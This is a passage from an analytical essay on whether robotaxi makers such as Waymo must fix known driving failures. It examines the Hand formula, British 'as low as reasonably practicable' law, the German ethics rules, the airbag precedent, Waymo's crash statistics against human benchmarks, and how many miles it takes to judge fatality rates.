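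Breaking a traffic rule is not always a failure, though. The European experts see the rules as a means to safety, and would consider letting a car mount the kerb to make way for an emergency vehicle. Koopman and Widen were stricter in 2024, and said manufacturers who dislike a rule should lobby to change the law. Koopman's later list allows deviations that a reasonable human driver would make. This is more sensible, because a car that could never cross a solid line might get stuck behind a parked fire engine.

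### The argument from foresight

A maker that knows about a failure knows roughly how the next victim will come to harm. Suppose the operator of the invented fleet has studied its crashes at emergency scenes and plans to drive another 100 million miles without a fix. It expects five injury crashes there. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − e⁻⁵ ≈ 99.3%

The operator cannot call that crash unforeseeable, because it knew that somebody would almost certainly get hurt in this way and chose to keep operating. It therefore seems responsible for the next firefighter's injury in a way that it isn't for an injury caused by a fault nobody had discovered.

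The near-certainty of harm cannot be the whole explanation, because the operator also expects 35 injury crashes in all other situations and is even surer that some of those will happen. But it knows which situation produces the five crashes, so it can look for a way to prevent them, while it may have no idea what would prevent the other 35. The argument therefore applies most clearly to a maker that has a fix and does not install it. If no fix exists, the maker may still be able to keep its cars away from the situation. If it can neither fix the failure nor avoid the situation without closing down the service, its responsibility for the five crashes starts to look much like its responsibility for the 35.

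Contractualism may give foresight some extra weight. Zameska, in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that we owe justification to actual people, so a standpoint we know belongs to somebody takes priority over one that may belong to nobody. This would justify doing more for an identified victim than for a statistical one. But when we know about a failure, we usually know the situation in which it occurs and not whom it will harm. We can't identify the firefighter a car will hit next year any more than the motorist it will hit at a junction.

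School buses are a partial exception, because a school district can name the children who cross in front of its buses every morning. On Zameska's view, these children's complaint may outweigh that of people, some not yet born, who will benefit only if robotaxis spread to other cities in ten years. But it does not obviously outweigh the complaint of motorists who would be in danger this year if Waymo's cars stopped driving.

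Knowing that a failure will cause crashes also doesn't establish whether to fix it first. If a maker knows that its cars misjudge left turns, it can foresee those crashes as clearly as the ones at emergency scenes. Under this argument, leaving either failure alone is wrong, so a maker with only one team of engineers will do something wrong whichever it starts with. To avoid that result, either the duty has to allow for limited resources or makers have to hire more engineers.

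### What people say they want

Koopman and Widen often argue from what the public will accept. Goodall reviews two surveys that tried to measure this. In the first, Liu and colleagues asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, what rate of road deaths they would accept from either human-driven or automated vehicles, with each person answering about only one kind. Half of those asked about human drivers would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles, but half of those asked about automated vehicles would accept only 0.028, a seventh as many. Liu and colleagues concluded that people would tolerate automated vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that the vehicles would need to be about a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable.

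For the second survey, Nees recruited 504 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants rated their own driving and then stated how safe an automated vehicle should be, compared with all drivers, before it could use public streets. Eighty-one percent considered themselves safer than the median driver. Two-thirds wanted the vehicle to be safer than they were, and most wanted it to be as good as the top 5% of drivers.

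Goodall finds problems in both. Liu and colleagues told respondents that American drivers cause 1.7 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, but gave no source for the figure, which is about a quarter of the real rate. Respondents wanted automated vehicles to be 90% safer than that figure, which would make them 98% safer than the actual American rate in 2018. They also wanted human drivers to be 27% safer than the figure they had seen, so some of the demand is for safer roads in general.

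Nees's results depend on how people rate their own driving. Goodall imagines a driver at the 40th percentile who believes he is at the 70th and asks for a vehicle at the 90th. The driver may want a vehicle as good as the best drivers, or he may want one 20 points better than himself, which would put it at the 60th. Goodall doubts that a survey can determine which he wants.

The sevenfold gap in Tianjin could be a bias, since a death is just as bad when a human driver causes it. People may also have reasons for it, because they have some control over a car they drive themselves and a software fault can appear in thousands of cars at once. The survey had no question about why people answered as they did, so its results cannot separate these explanations.

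Both surveys also included questions about overall safety. Neither included a question about whether people would accept a system with an excellent overall record but a bad one around school buses, which is where Koopman and Widen disagree with people who judge by the total. The results might support a stricter positive risk balance, say 80% fewer crashes instead of 10%, but they provide almost no evidence for a separate rule about known failures. Using them to support such a rule requires assuming that people who demand very high safety overall would also object to failures concentrated in one kind of situation.

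More recent evidence comes only slightly closer. Koopman cites a study published by the American Automobile Association in early 2025, in which a majority feared for their safety with self-driving technology. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman cite J.D. Power consumer research that found a persistent gap between people's growing awareness of automation and their rising expectations of safety and transparency. They blame the steady flow of reports about robotaxis that drive into floodwater, pass stopped school buses or block emergency vehicles. This explanation is plausible, but neither study, as described, tested whether those reports caused the distrust.

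Even a perfect survey showing that the public will reject cars that pass stopped school buses would give makers only a business reason to fix the problem. That reason would disappear if people stopped paying attention. The arguments from fairness and foresight are better grounds for a duty because they don't depend on public attention.

### Where the rule becomes hard to apply

Koopman calls his example of the 10,000 children extreme, but says that real outcomes would differ from it only in degree. Whether a failure crosses a threshold is also a question of degree, though. Failures range from thousands of dead children to a car that enters an empty closed lane and hurts nobody. Koopman counts running a red light or blocking a fire station's driveway as a safety problem even before anyone has died. He is right that harmless incidents can be warnings, as with the student in Austin. But to distinguish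 a warning from a harmless oddity, a regulator has to estimate how often such incidents will end badly and how badly. That means calculating expected harm, which the thresholds were supposed to make less decisive.

Another problem with the rule against risk transfer is that almost any change in transport leaves some group worse off. Goodall's figures for 2008 to 2017 show that, per mile travelled, bus passengers died about a twentieth as often as people in cars. Yet buses killed 1.6 people outside the vehicle per 100 million miles, and cars killed 0.8. By that measure buses transfer risk from passengers to pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists, but few people would ban buses for that reason. Per hour of driving, however, buses killed slightly fewer people outside the vehicle than cars did, and each bus also carries more passengers. Whether a system breaks the rule can therefore depend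 on the unit a regulator chooses.

Whether a system appears to make some group worse off can also depend on how many groups the regulator checks. Suppose a system is exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 50 groups, and each group's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one group will wrongly appear to be worse off. Koopman's requirement avoids some of these false alarms by ruling out only a substantive increase in risk. Someone still has to decide what counts as substantive before seeing the results, or a company and its critics will each pick the groups that suit them.

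Another objection is that the list of known failures never ends. Yoshida and Koopman agree that rare situations are "a forever problem" and that no maker can catch them all. They think a car can still be safe if it detects that it can't handle a situation, gets somewhere safe for the moment and calls a person who can help. The endless list would then be much less of an obstacle, because the maker would not have to prepare the car for every situation in advance. But this works only when the car detects that something is wrong. Waymo's school bus failure came from software that misjudged what other road users were about to do, and a car that confidently misjudges a situation would not call for help.

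To meet his thresholds, Koopman would accept starting with a system that saves perhaps "not-quite-as-many" lives and improving the total later. He does not say how large a shortfall would be too large. One reader of his essay pointed out that a strictly enforced limit of 40 mph on interstate highways would reduce crashes, and that society would not and should not accept it. People give up some safety for other things they value, and a requirement that could never be relaxed, whatever the consequences, would be unlike almost every other rule of the road.

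The hardest case is a system already in service when its maker discovers the failure. If an acceptable system can have no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall, each such discovery makes the system unacceptable until it is fixed, and applying the rule literally means taking it off the road. In the invented example, that meant 160 more injury crashes over 100 million miles. A defender of the thresholds could allow the cars to keep driving under restrictions while engineers work on a fix, as recalls often do. That would be reasonable, but it means giving the overall record some weight even while the system fails a requirement.

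## The case for fixing known failures when the fix is reasonable

People who take the middle position compare a driving system with the same system after the fix, rather than with human drivers. On this view, the maker of the invented system must end its crashes at emergency scenes if engineers can do so for a modest sum, even though its cars crash 80% less often than human drivers overall. That holds even if its cars already handle fire engines better than people do. If nobody can find a fix at a reasonable price, the maker may leave the failure in place, even if its cars crash at emergency scenes five times as often as human drivers.

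A comparison with human drivers can hide the harm done by the automation itself. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with a death rate 10% below that of the ordinary fleet, where the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver makes each car more dangerous than it would be with a person at the wheel, so the maker could save lives by leaving it switched off. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, and cite an analysis by Goodall in which early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off.

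### Weighing the burden against the harm

American lawyers know the basic idea as the Hand formula. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand considered a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while nobody from its crew was aboard. He reasoned that the owner owed a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the loss if the accident happens. He concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

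Suppose the invented fleet drives 200 million miles a year, so it has 10 injury crashes a year at emergency scenes. Suppose also that the average injury crash does $500,000 of harm, and that the maker will replace the software in three years anyway. A fix would then prevent $15 million of harm over those three years, and the maker is obliged to make it if it costs less than that.

The calculation has to include the fix's side effects. A car newly programmed to brake for flashing lights may also brake for a breakdown truck on the far side of the road and be hit from behind. If the fix caused four such injury crashes a year, its value would fall from $15 million to $9 million. If it caused 12, it would do more harm than good.

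British safety law has a stricter version, in which an employer must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In 1949 the English Court of Appeal dealt with the death of a miner in an underground road that had partly collapsed. It held that a mine owner could omit a precaution only if the cost was grossly out of proportion to the risk. In Hand's notation the maker must act when

B < k × P × L

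with k well above 1. The court gave no figure for k. If it were 3, the maker of the invented system would have to spend up to $45 million. The British rule also requires the owner to prove the disproportion, which matters when only the maker knows what a fix costs.

Engineers have adopted the British principle as one of several grounds for accepting a risk. ISO 21448 is an international standard on hazards from vehicle systems that work as designed but not well enough. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the grounds it lists include a positive risk balance and "as low as reasonably practicable", which calls for assessing whether further measures are feasible. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes requiring a system to meet criteria for both its total performance and its performance in particular scenarios, and to keep meeting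 them after release.

The phrase "absence of unreasonable risk" allows the same weighing, since a risk can be unreasonable because it would have been easy to remove. Nolte and colleagues point out that the burden includes lost mobility. A car that crept past every parked vehicle might never hit a fire engine, but few people would ride in it. Nolte and colleagues also report that a UN regulation on automated driving refers to collisions that are "reasonable foreseeable and preventable". A known failure is foreseeable by definition, so any dispute will be about whether the maker could reasonably have prevented it.

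### The German rules of 2017

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) came close to stating the middle position. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the head of the federation of German consumer organisations. Under their third rule, "technologically unavoidable residual risks" do not rule out introducing automated driving if the risk balance is positive. This allowance does not cover a failure that engineers know how to fix, because such a failure is avoidable.

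Under the fifth rule, developers should use every technological option. The Commission's examples are sensors, brakes, signals for people at risk, "intelligent" roads and limiting the cars to traffic environments they can control. A maker that has no software fix for failures involving fire engines therefore still has other options to try.

The Commission was less clear about cost. It said that before release, the technology should prevent accidents wherever "practically possible", but that systems already on the road need to be improved only where reasonable. Read literally, this would require a maker to pay almost any price to remove a failure before launch but let it weigh the cost afterwards. The difference may be deliberate, since design changes are usually cheaper before release, but it would mean that failures first discovered on the road are treated more leniently.

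The Commission compared collision avoidance systems with airbags and seat belts. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death remains a wrong, but the maker is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to minimise such risks. This reasoning is attractive in the case of the firefighter hit by a car because of a failure nobody can yet fix, since it lets her family say that she was wronged and the maker say that it met its obligations. People who count only total harm have trouble explaining why she was wronged, while those who insist on removing every serious known failure have trouble explaining how the maker could have met its obligations.

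The Commission would also allow makers to program cars to minimise the number of victims, if this lowered the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to vaccination, where nobody knows beforehand who will suffer the rare bad reaction. The fire engine failure is different, because people who work at emergency scenes know that the extra risk falls on them. But the Commission was discussing how a car should behave when it cannot avoid hurting somebody, so its condition applies only loosely to a failure of perception.

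### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo's own standard is the absence of unreasonable risk. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, all Waymo employees, set out 12 criteria for approving a release. They argue that a developer needs to judge a system both by its total outcomes and by its behaviour in single events. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies this analysis before it installs safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or introduces a new vehicle. Waymo was still referring readers to the same criteria in September 2026 (Waymo, 2026).

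Only one of the 12 is mainly about the average. It compares the predicted collision rate per million miles, at each severity level, with an adjusted human benchmark. Three others cover hazards in the system's design, cyberattacks and checks on technical requirements. The remaining eight are the most likely to reveal a failure that doesn't show up in the average.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
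|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start, scored by group of scenarios against a reference model of driver behaviour |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, including delays to other vehicles |
| Road rules | Minimum scores for groups of scenarios, and rates of compliance with priority rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and scooter riders |
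| High severity | Foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, with deadlines for the larger risks |
| Field safety | New dangers that appear in service, with partial or full suspension as a possible response |

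Waymo would probably handle a known failure through risk management. If the risk stays above "very low" after Waymo has tried to reduce it, the failure becomes an "Escalated Issue". Someone must review and approve each one, and engineers must resolve it within a set time. The cars can therefore keep driving with a serious failure unresolved, but only for a limited time, which is roughly what the middle position recommends.

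Those who approve a release also decide how the cars may use it. They can prohibit driving in dense fog, install the software on a few cars first, cap the fleet's total miles, or do more of the driving in cities that the system handles well. Each of these measures reduces the number of times the cars encounter situations they handle badly.

Under Koopman's thresholds, a single failed requirement makes a system unacceptable. Favarò and colleagues, describing Waymo's approach, write that no criterion dominates the others and that one failing indicator seldom makes a risk unreasonable. They add, however, that single events have blocked a deployment or restricted one already under way.

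Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the process is, because the paper leaves out Waymo's targets and the 12 criteria don't include the cost of a fix. The school bus failure, for example, came with a software release, and Waymo says it reviews such releases for compliance with road rules. Either the review missed the failure or Waymo's managers judged the remaining risk acceptable, but the published criteria are too general to show which.

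### A duty to fix without a duty to stop

The hypothetical fleet drives 200 million miles a year and has 80 injury crashes, while human drivers would have 400 over the same distance. Replacing the fleet with human drivers for a year would prevent its 10 crashes at emergency scenes but cause 320 more injury crashes overall. Suppose the engineers need two weeks to write and test the fix.

| Injury crashes in two weeks | Fleet keeps driving | Human drivers take over |
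|---|---|---|
| Emergency scenes | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Everywhere else | 2.7 | 15.3 |
| All driving | 3.1 | 15.4 |

Stopping the fleet prevents 0.4 crashes at emergency scenes but leads to about 12 more crashes overall. A shorter stop shrinks both numbers together, so it still increases the total. The maker must fix the failure, but on these figures it would be wrong to stop all its cars until it has. The failure would have to cause 330 crashes a year, 33 times as many as it does, for stopping the fleet to reduce total crashes.

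The calculation assumes that every rider switches to an average human driver, but some would take a bus, stay at home, or ride with a sober taxi driver in a fairly new car. If the replacement drivers crashed half as often as average, a two-week stop would lead to about five extra crashes instead of 12. The result would be the same if half the fleet's miles were driven without passengers, because human drivers would then replace only half the miles. If both were true, the stop would lead to fewer than one extra crash, and a small error in any of the estimates could reverse the conclusion.

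It also assumes that the maker knows how dangerous the failure is, but makers often don't know this when they first discover a failure. Suppose engineers find that a new release sometimes ignores flashing lights. They think it will probably cause 10 crashes a year but might cause 1,000. If the chance of the higher figure is more than about one in three, stopping the fleet lowers the expected number of crashes. The engineers might need only a few days to rule out the higher figure, and the cars could then return to the road, so a short stop to measure the failure is easier to defend than a long one to fix it.

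A maker can also suspend part of the service. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes temporarily deactivating the system on certain sections of road as a way to keep the remaining risk acceptable.

Once the fix exists, there is little argument for driving without it. If installing it kept each car off the road for an hour, there would be a one-time increase of about 0.04 crashes across the whole fleet, but the fix would prevent 10 a year. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving suggested that a car should check for critical updates and show the automated function as unavailable if one is missing. This would stop automated driving until the update was installed, with little loss of safety.

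### What happened with airbags

American regulators faced a similar choice over airbags in the 1990s. An airbag has to fill before the person behind it hits the dashboard, so it pushes hardest in its first moments. That force can hit the head or neck of anyone already close to the airbag's cover. A rear-facing infant seat puts a baby's head there, and unbelted children slid forward into the same place when the driver braked. Most of the resulting deaths happened in low-speed crashes that the victims would probably have survived without an airbag.

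In November 1996 NHTSA described its position as a "serious dilemma". It estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 people, but they had also killed 31 children, 19 drivers and one adult passenger. That is about 33 lives saved for each death, close to the ratio in the invented example. But the overall ratio doesn't show how much worse the balance was for people in the passenger seat. Airbags had saved 164 of them and killed 32, nearly all children, or about five saved for each death.

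The agency kept airbags in cars and tried to reduce the deaths they caused. It first publicly warned parents in 1991. From 1995, manufacturers could fit an airbag off switch in new vehicles whose back seat was missing or too small for a child seat. In 1996, a coalition of regulators, companies and safety groups pledged almost $10 million, largely for a campaign to get people to wear seat belts and put children in the back. In March 1997, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* relaxed the agency's requirements so that manufacturers could quickly weaken the airbags in new cars. The agency called this an interim solution.

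Airbag pressure rose more slowly in 1998 models than in 1997 models, on average by about 22% for drivers' airbags and 14% for passengers'. In their first 27 months on the road, 1998 models had 0.48 airbag deaths per million registered vehicles, compared with 1.43 for the previous two model years. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) reports this 66% drop and attributes part of it to changes in behaviour. In cars with passenger airbags, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back rose from about 70% in 1995 to about 90% in 1999.

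That document also required advanced airbags. To protect infants and young children, makers could use an airbag that switches itself off when a child is in the seat, or one that inflates gently enough not to cause serious injury. The agency tightened the rules even though airbags had by then saved an estimated 5,303 people and killed 158 in confirmed cases, an overall ratio of about 33 to one.

The fix may have had a serious side effect. NHTSA had to set the speed for a barrier crash test with unbelted dummies, and a faster test requires a more powerful airbag. It chose 25 mph, the lower of two proposed speeds, because the effects were uncertain and it wanted to put the people most at risk first. It made the speed provisional while it gathered more data. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wanted a 30 mph test, accused the government of having "signed death warrants for thousands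 of people". It claimed that, by the Department of Transportation's own estimates, the weaker test would lead to 200 to 400 more deaths a year. If that were right, the choice would have caused more deaths each year than airbags had been confirmed to cause in a decade. But the figure comes from a campaigner in the dispute, and NHTSA expected carmakers to maintain the protection they already provided.

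Deaths caused by frontal air bags almost stopped. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) lists 284 confirmed deaths up to the start of that year, including those of 180 children. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, the agency confirmed two cases in 2007 and one in 2008, then ended its routine reports. Nearly 90% of all the deaths were in vehicles built before 1998. The agency has presented the episode as a model for dealing with other safety problems.

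The airbag case is a good precedent for the middle position. Regulators kept airbags in cars while engineers improved them, and did not excuse the deaths they caused on the grounds that they saved 33 lives for each one. But the fix was slow. NHTSA confirmed the first death in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993, but did not let makers weaken the airbags until 1997. Millions of older cars kept the original design, and people went on dying in them for years. A company that can send new software to its whole fleet has much less excuse for taking that long.

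The comparison with airbags is weakest on who bears the risk. Airbags mostly killed people in the cars they were fitted to, and parents who knew of the danger could put their children in the back. Firefighters cannot protect themselves from a passing robotaxi so easily. The engineering problem was also different, because the same force that killed children saved unbelted adults. Training a car to recognise fire engines need not make it worse at other tasks, though it might brake unnecessarily more often.

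NHTSA also had its own evidence, because its investigators examined suspected airbag deaths one by one and could count the victims and see how they had been sitting. With a driving system, the maker holds most of the evidence about a failure and nearly all the evidence about what a fix would cost.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Waymo sets its own safety targets and approves its own releases. A committee of senior managers recommends targets for each release, and a Safety Board approves the targets and then the release. A team separate from the people who run the process documents and challenges it, and another reviewer checks for bias, but both are internal. Favarò and colleagues accept that industry and regulators will eventually have to agree on minimum benchmarks.

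The people at risk may assess that risk differently from the company. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the school district's police chief as saying that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment" when it refused to suspend service around Austin's schools. On the middle position, Waymo's record with pedestrians doesn't affect whether it owed a fix. That record is somewhat relevant to whether Waymo should have suspended service, but for a suspension limited to school hours, the relevant figure is how many crashes the cars prevent during those hours.

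California leaves the initial decision to a public agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues a permit only if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, according to the state's utilities commission (CPUC 2026). A company also needs the department's approval before making certain changes, such as expanding to new areas. This review works best for failures known when the company applies. Waymo's school bus and closed-lane failures came to light after its cars had begun carrying passengers.

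Even a well-placed regulator has trouble if only the maker knows the cost. Suppose the fix for the invented system would cost $10 million and prevent $15 million of harm. The maker would have to make the fix under either formula. But if it claims a cost of $60 million, it has no such duty under either, even with k set at 3. An honest maker can also get the figure badly wrong, because nobody knows how long a software problem will take to solve until it is solved.

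The simplest remedy is to require the maker to prove its figure, as British law does. The maker would have to show the regulator its plans and explain why cheaper measures won't work. The regulator can also look at competitors. If a rival's cars pass fire engines safely, a fix is clearly possible, although it may cost more on a car with different sensors. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted manufacturers to send the errors they identify to an independent public institution, which would keep a catalogue of dangerous situations. A regulator with this catalogue would know which failures other companies had already dealt with.

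Another option is for the regulator to charge the maker for the harm and let it decide privately whether the fix is worth the cost. If the maker had to pay $500,000 for every injury crash at an emergency scene, fixing the failure would save it $15 million, so it would do so whenever the true cost of the fix was lower. Liability law already has some of this effect. But a charge for injuries doesn't apply when a car passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody, so the regulator would also have to charge for dangerous failures that injure no one.

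The duty to fix known failures must also cover the search for fixes. Otherwise, a maker could avoid it by never looking for a fix and truthfully reporting that it knows of none. If a $200,000 investigation has a one in five chance of leading to a cheap fix worth $15 million, its expected value is about $3 million, and the maker is obliged to investigate for the same reason it would be obliged to make the fix. A regulator can enforce a duty to investigate more easily than a duty to fix, by setting a deadline for the maker to explain why its cars keep failing.

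## What overall crash figures can and cannot show

All three positions assume that the driving system is safer than human drivers overall. In the United States, Waymo is the only robotaxi company that has published enough data for outsiders to test that claim. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to report the miles their cars drive, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes a spokesman for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, as saying there were too few data to draw any conclusions about Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis.

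### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. On its safety data hub, Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
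| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These rates correspond to about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023, and to three serious or fatal crashes where they would have had 58. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit a count reasonably well. If the human rates are exact, the interval runs from 79% to 85% fewer for injury crashes and from about 85% to 99% fewer for serious ones, so the reduction in serious crashes is larger but less certain. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it can get a police report that confirms it. If one serious crash went uncounted because a report was missing, the true reduction would be 93% rather than 95%.

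Waymo avoids the most injury crashes at intersections, where its cars had 15 instead of an expected 404, a 96% reduction. Its earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found the same reduction over 56.7 million miles, with an interval from 87% to 99%. The percentage reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, the other driver probably ran into the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into them from behind only 40% less often.

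### How the choice of human benchmark changes the result

The human rate of 3.77 is an estimate. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and official mileage from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and everything except passenger vehicles. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The local human rates range from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates in those cities are 0.56 and 0.67. If Waymo compared its San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers, it would report 66% fewer injury crashes instead of 90%. Local drivers are the right comparison, but the differences between cities in Waymo's results come mostly from differences in the human crash rates.

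NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report every one it knows about. Waymo therefore also raises the human injury rate to account for the unreported crashes. It doesn't do this for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably make its cars look slightly less safe relative to human drivers than they are.

Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human-driven cars adds two to the human total, which is correct because each car drove its own miles and had a crash. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing the number of human crashes by the number of miles makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

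The average human-driven car is older than a Waymo and has fewer safety features. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, using recent cars as a second benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. These figures imply that the newest cars had about a fifth fewer bodily-injury claims than average.

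The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo has no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The table below is based on the illustrative assumption that impaired drivers account for a third of human injury crashes and almost none of the miles.

| Human benchmark | Waymo's reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
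| As published | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 74% |
| Newer cars only, with a fifth fewer injury crashes | 78% |
| Unimpaired drivers only | 73% |
| All three changes together | 51% |

The last row overcorrects, because it ignores unreported crashes and may remove some drunk drivers in old cars twice. Waymo's cars still come out well ahead, so for injuries, arguments about the benchmark are mostly about how much safer the cars are.

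The right benchmark depends on the purpose of the comparison. A city that wants to know how robotaxis affect safety on its streets should compare them with the people who drive there now, including drunk drivers. Testing Koopman's requirement that a system avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver requires a stricter comparison, and the data for that are poor. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, covered a report that put Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. The report relied on three Waymo crashes, and its researchers later retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data.

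Injury counts are hard to compare because robotaxis often drive empty. Koopman told Zipper that he would expect robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as regular taxis, because they are empty half the time and carry fewer people the rest of the time. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify crash reports and found that somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

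That gap concerns how often a crash hurts someone, not how often cars crash. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer, though it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

### What outside researchers make of the record

The IIHS researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police in each case. They disregarded the cars' expensive sensors and company branding. If two of the three researchers did not agree, all three discussed the case. This method avoided Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes judged serious enough for a police call in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

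The results varied widely by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin. The Austin figure means almost nothing because the sample is so small. Collision Repair Mag reported that it covered about 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would have had about two crashes.

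For San Francisco, Waymo's hub shows 90% fewer injury crashes, which gives a very different idea of how safe the cars are than the IIHS figure does. IIHS included many crashes that hurt nobody, and its human drivers came from the whole urban area, without extra weight for the dense districts where Waymo does most of its driving. Both differences probably contribute to the gap.

In Zipper's article, published six months before the IIHS study, Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, said he had not seen any "unbiased, transparent analysis" of automated vehicle safety. IIHS has supplied much of what he wanted, but it still had to use Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports written by the companies. Those reports omit details. Among incidents for which a company had named a police agency in the form, Jang's method classed 46% as too minor to report because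 the written description did not mention the police. Researchers who rely on the descriptions may therefore count too few crashes.

Zipper also argues that robotaxis could increase deaths by increasing traffic, even if each mile is safer. Waymo replies that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes rose, but this is the wrong threshold. If its cars crash 80% less often per mile, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced for crashes to increase. That seems unlikely, even counting miles driven empty and trips that riders would otherwise have taken by bus.

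Zipper concluded that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the evidence suggests Waymos are "staggeringly safer". The Argument has the better case on injuries, at least for Waymo on city streets, but Zipper is right that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are less likely to be in fatal crashes.

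### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Suppose that crashes of some kind happen independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

If this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. It equals 5% when rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A record of n miles without a crash therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that

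r < 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Waymo's hub lists 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the rule shows that this is strong evidence of safety in Los Angeles and weak evidence in Atlanta. In Los Angeles the cars drove 67.1 million miles without a serious-injury crash, so the true rate is probably below 0.045 per million miles, which is at least 70% lower than the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta they drove only 8.6 million miles, so the limit is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would average about two serious-injury crashes over that distance and would have about a 15% chance of none.

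Fatal crashes are much rarer than other crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. If we round this to one, a fleet has to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers, and 1.5 billion to show that it is 80% better.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall short of the first figure, and they include fatal crashes. Zipper reported two in the first 127 million miles, although Waymo's cars were not directly responsible for either. With two fatal crashes, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3, so the fleet would need to reach a total of 630 million miles without a third fatal crash. Koopman has estimated that clear comparisons will need about 2 billion miles. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet was adding about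 50 million a quarter. At that pace it would reach 2 billion in a little over eight years.

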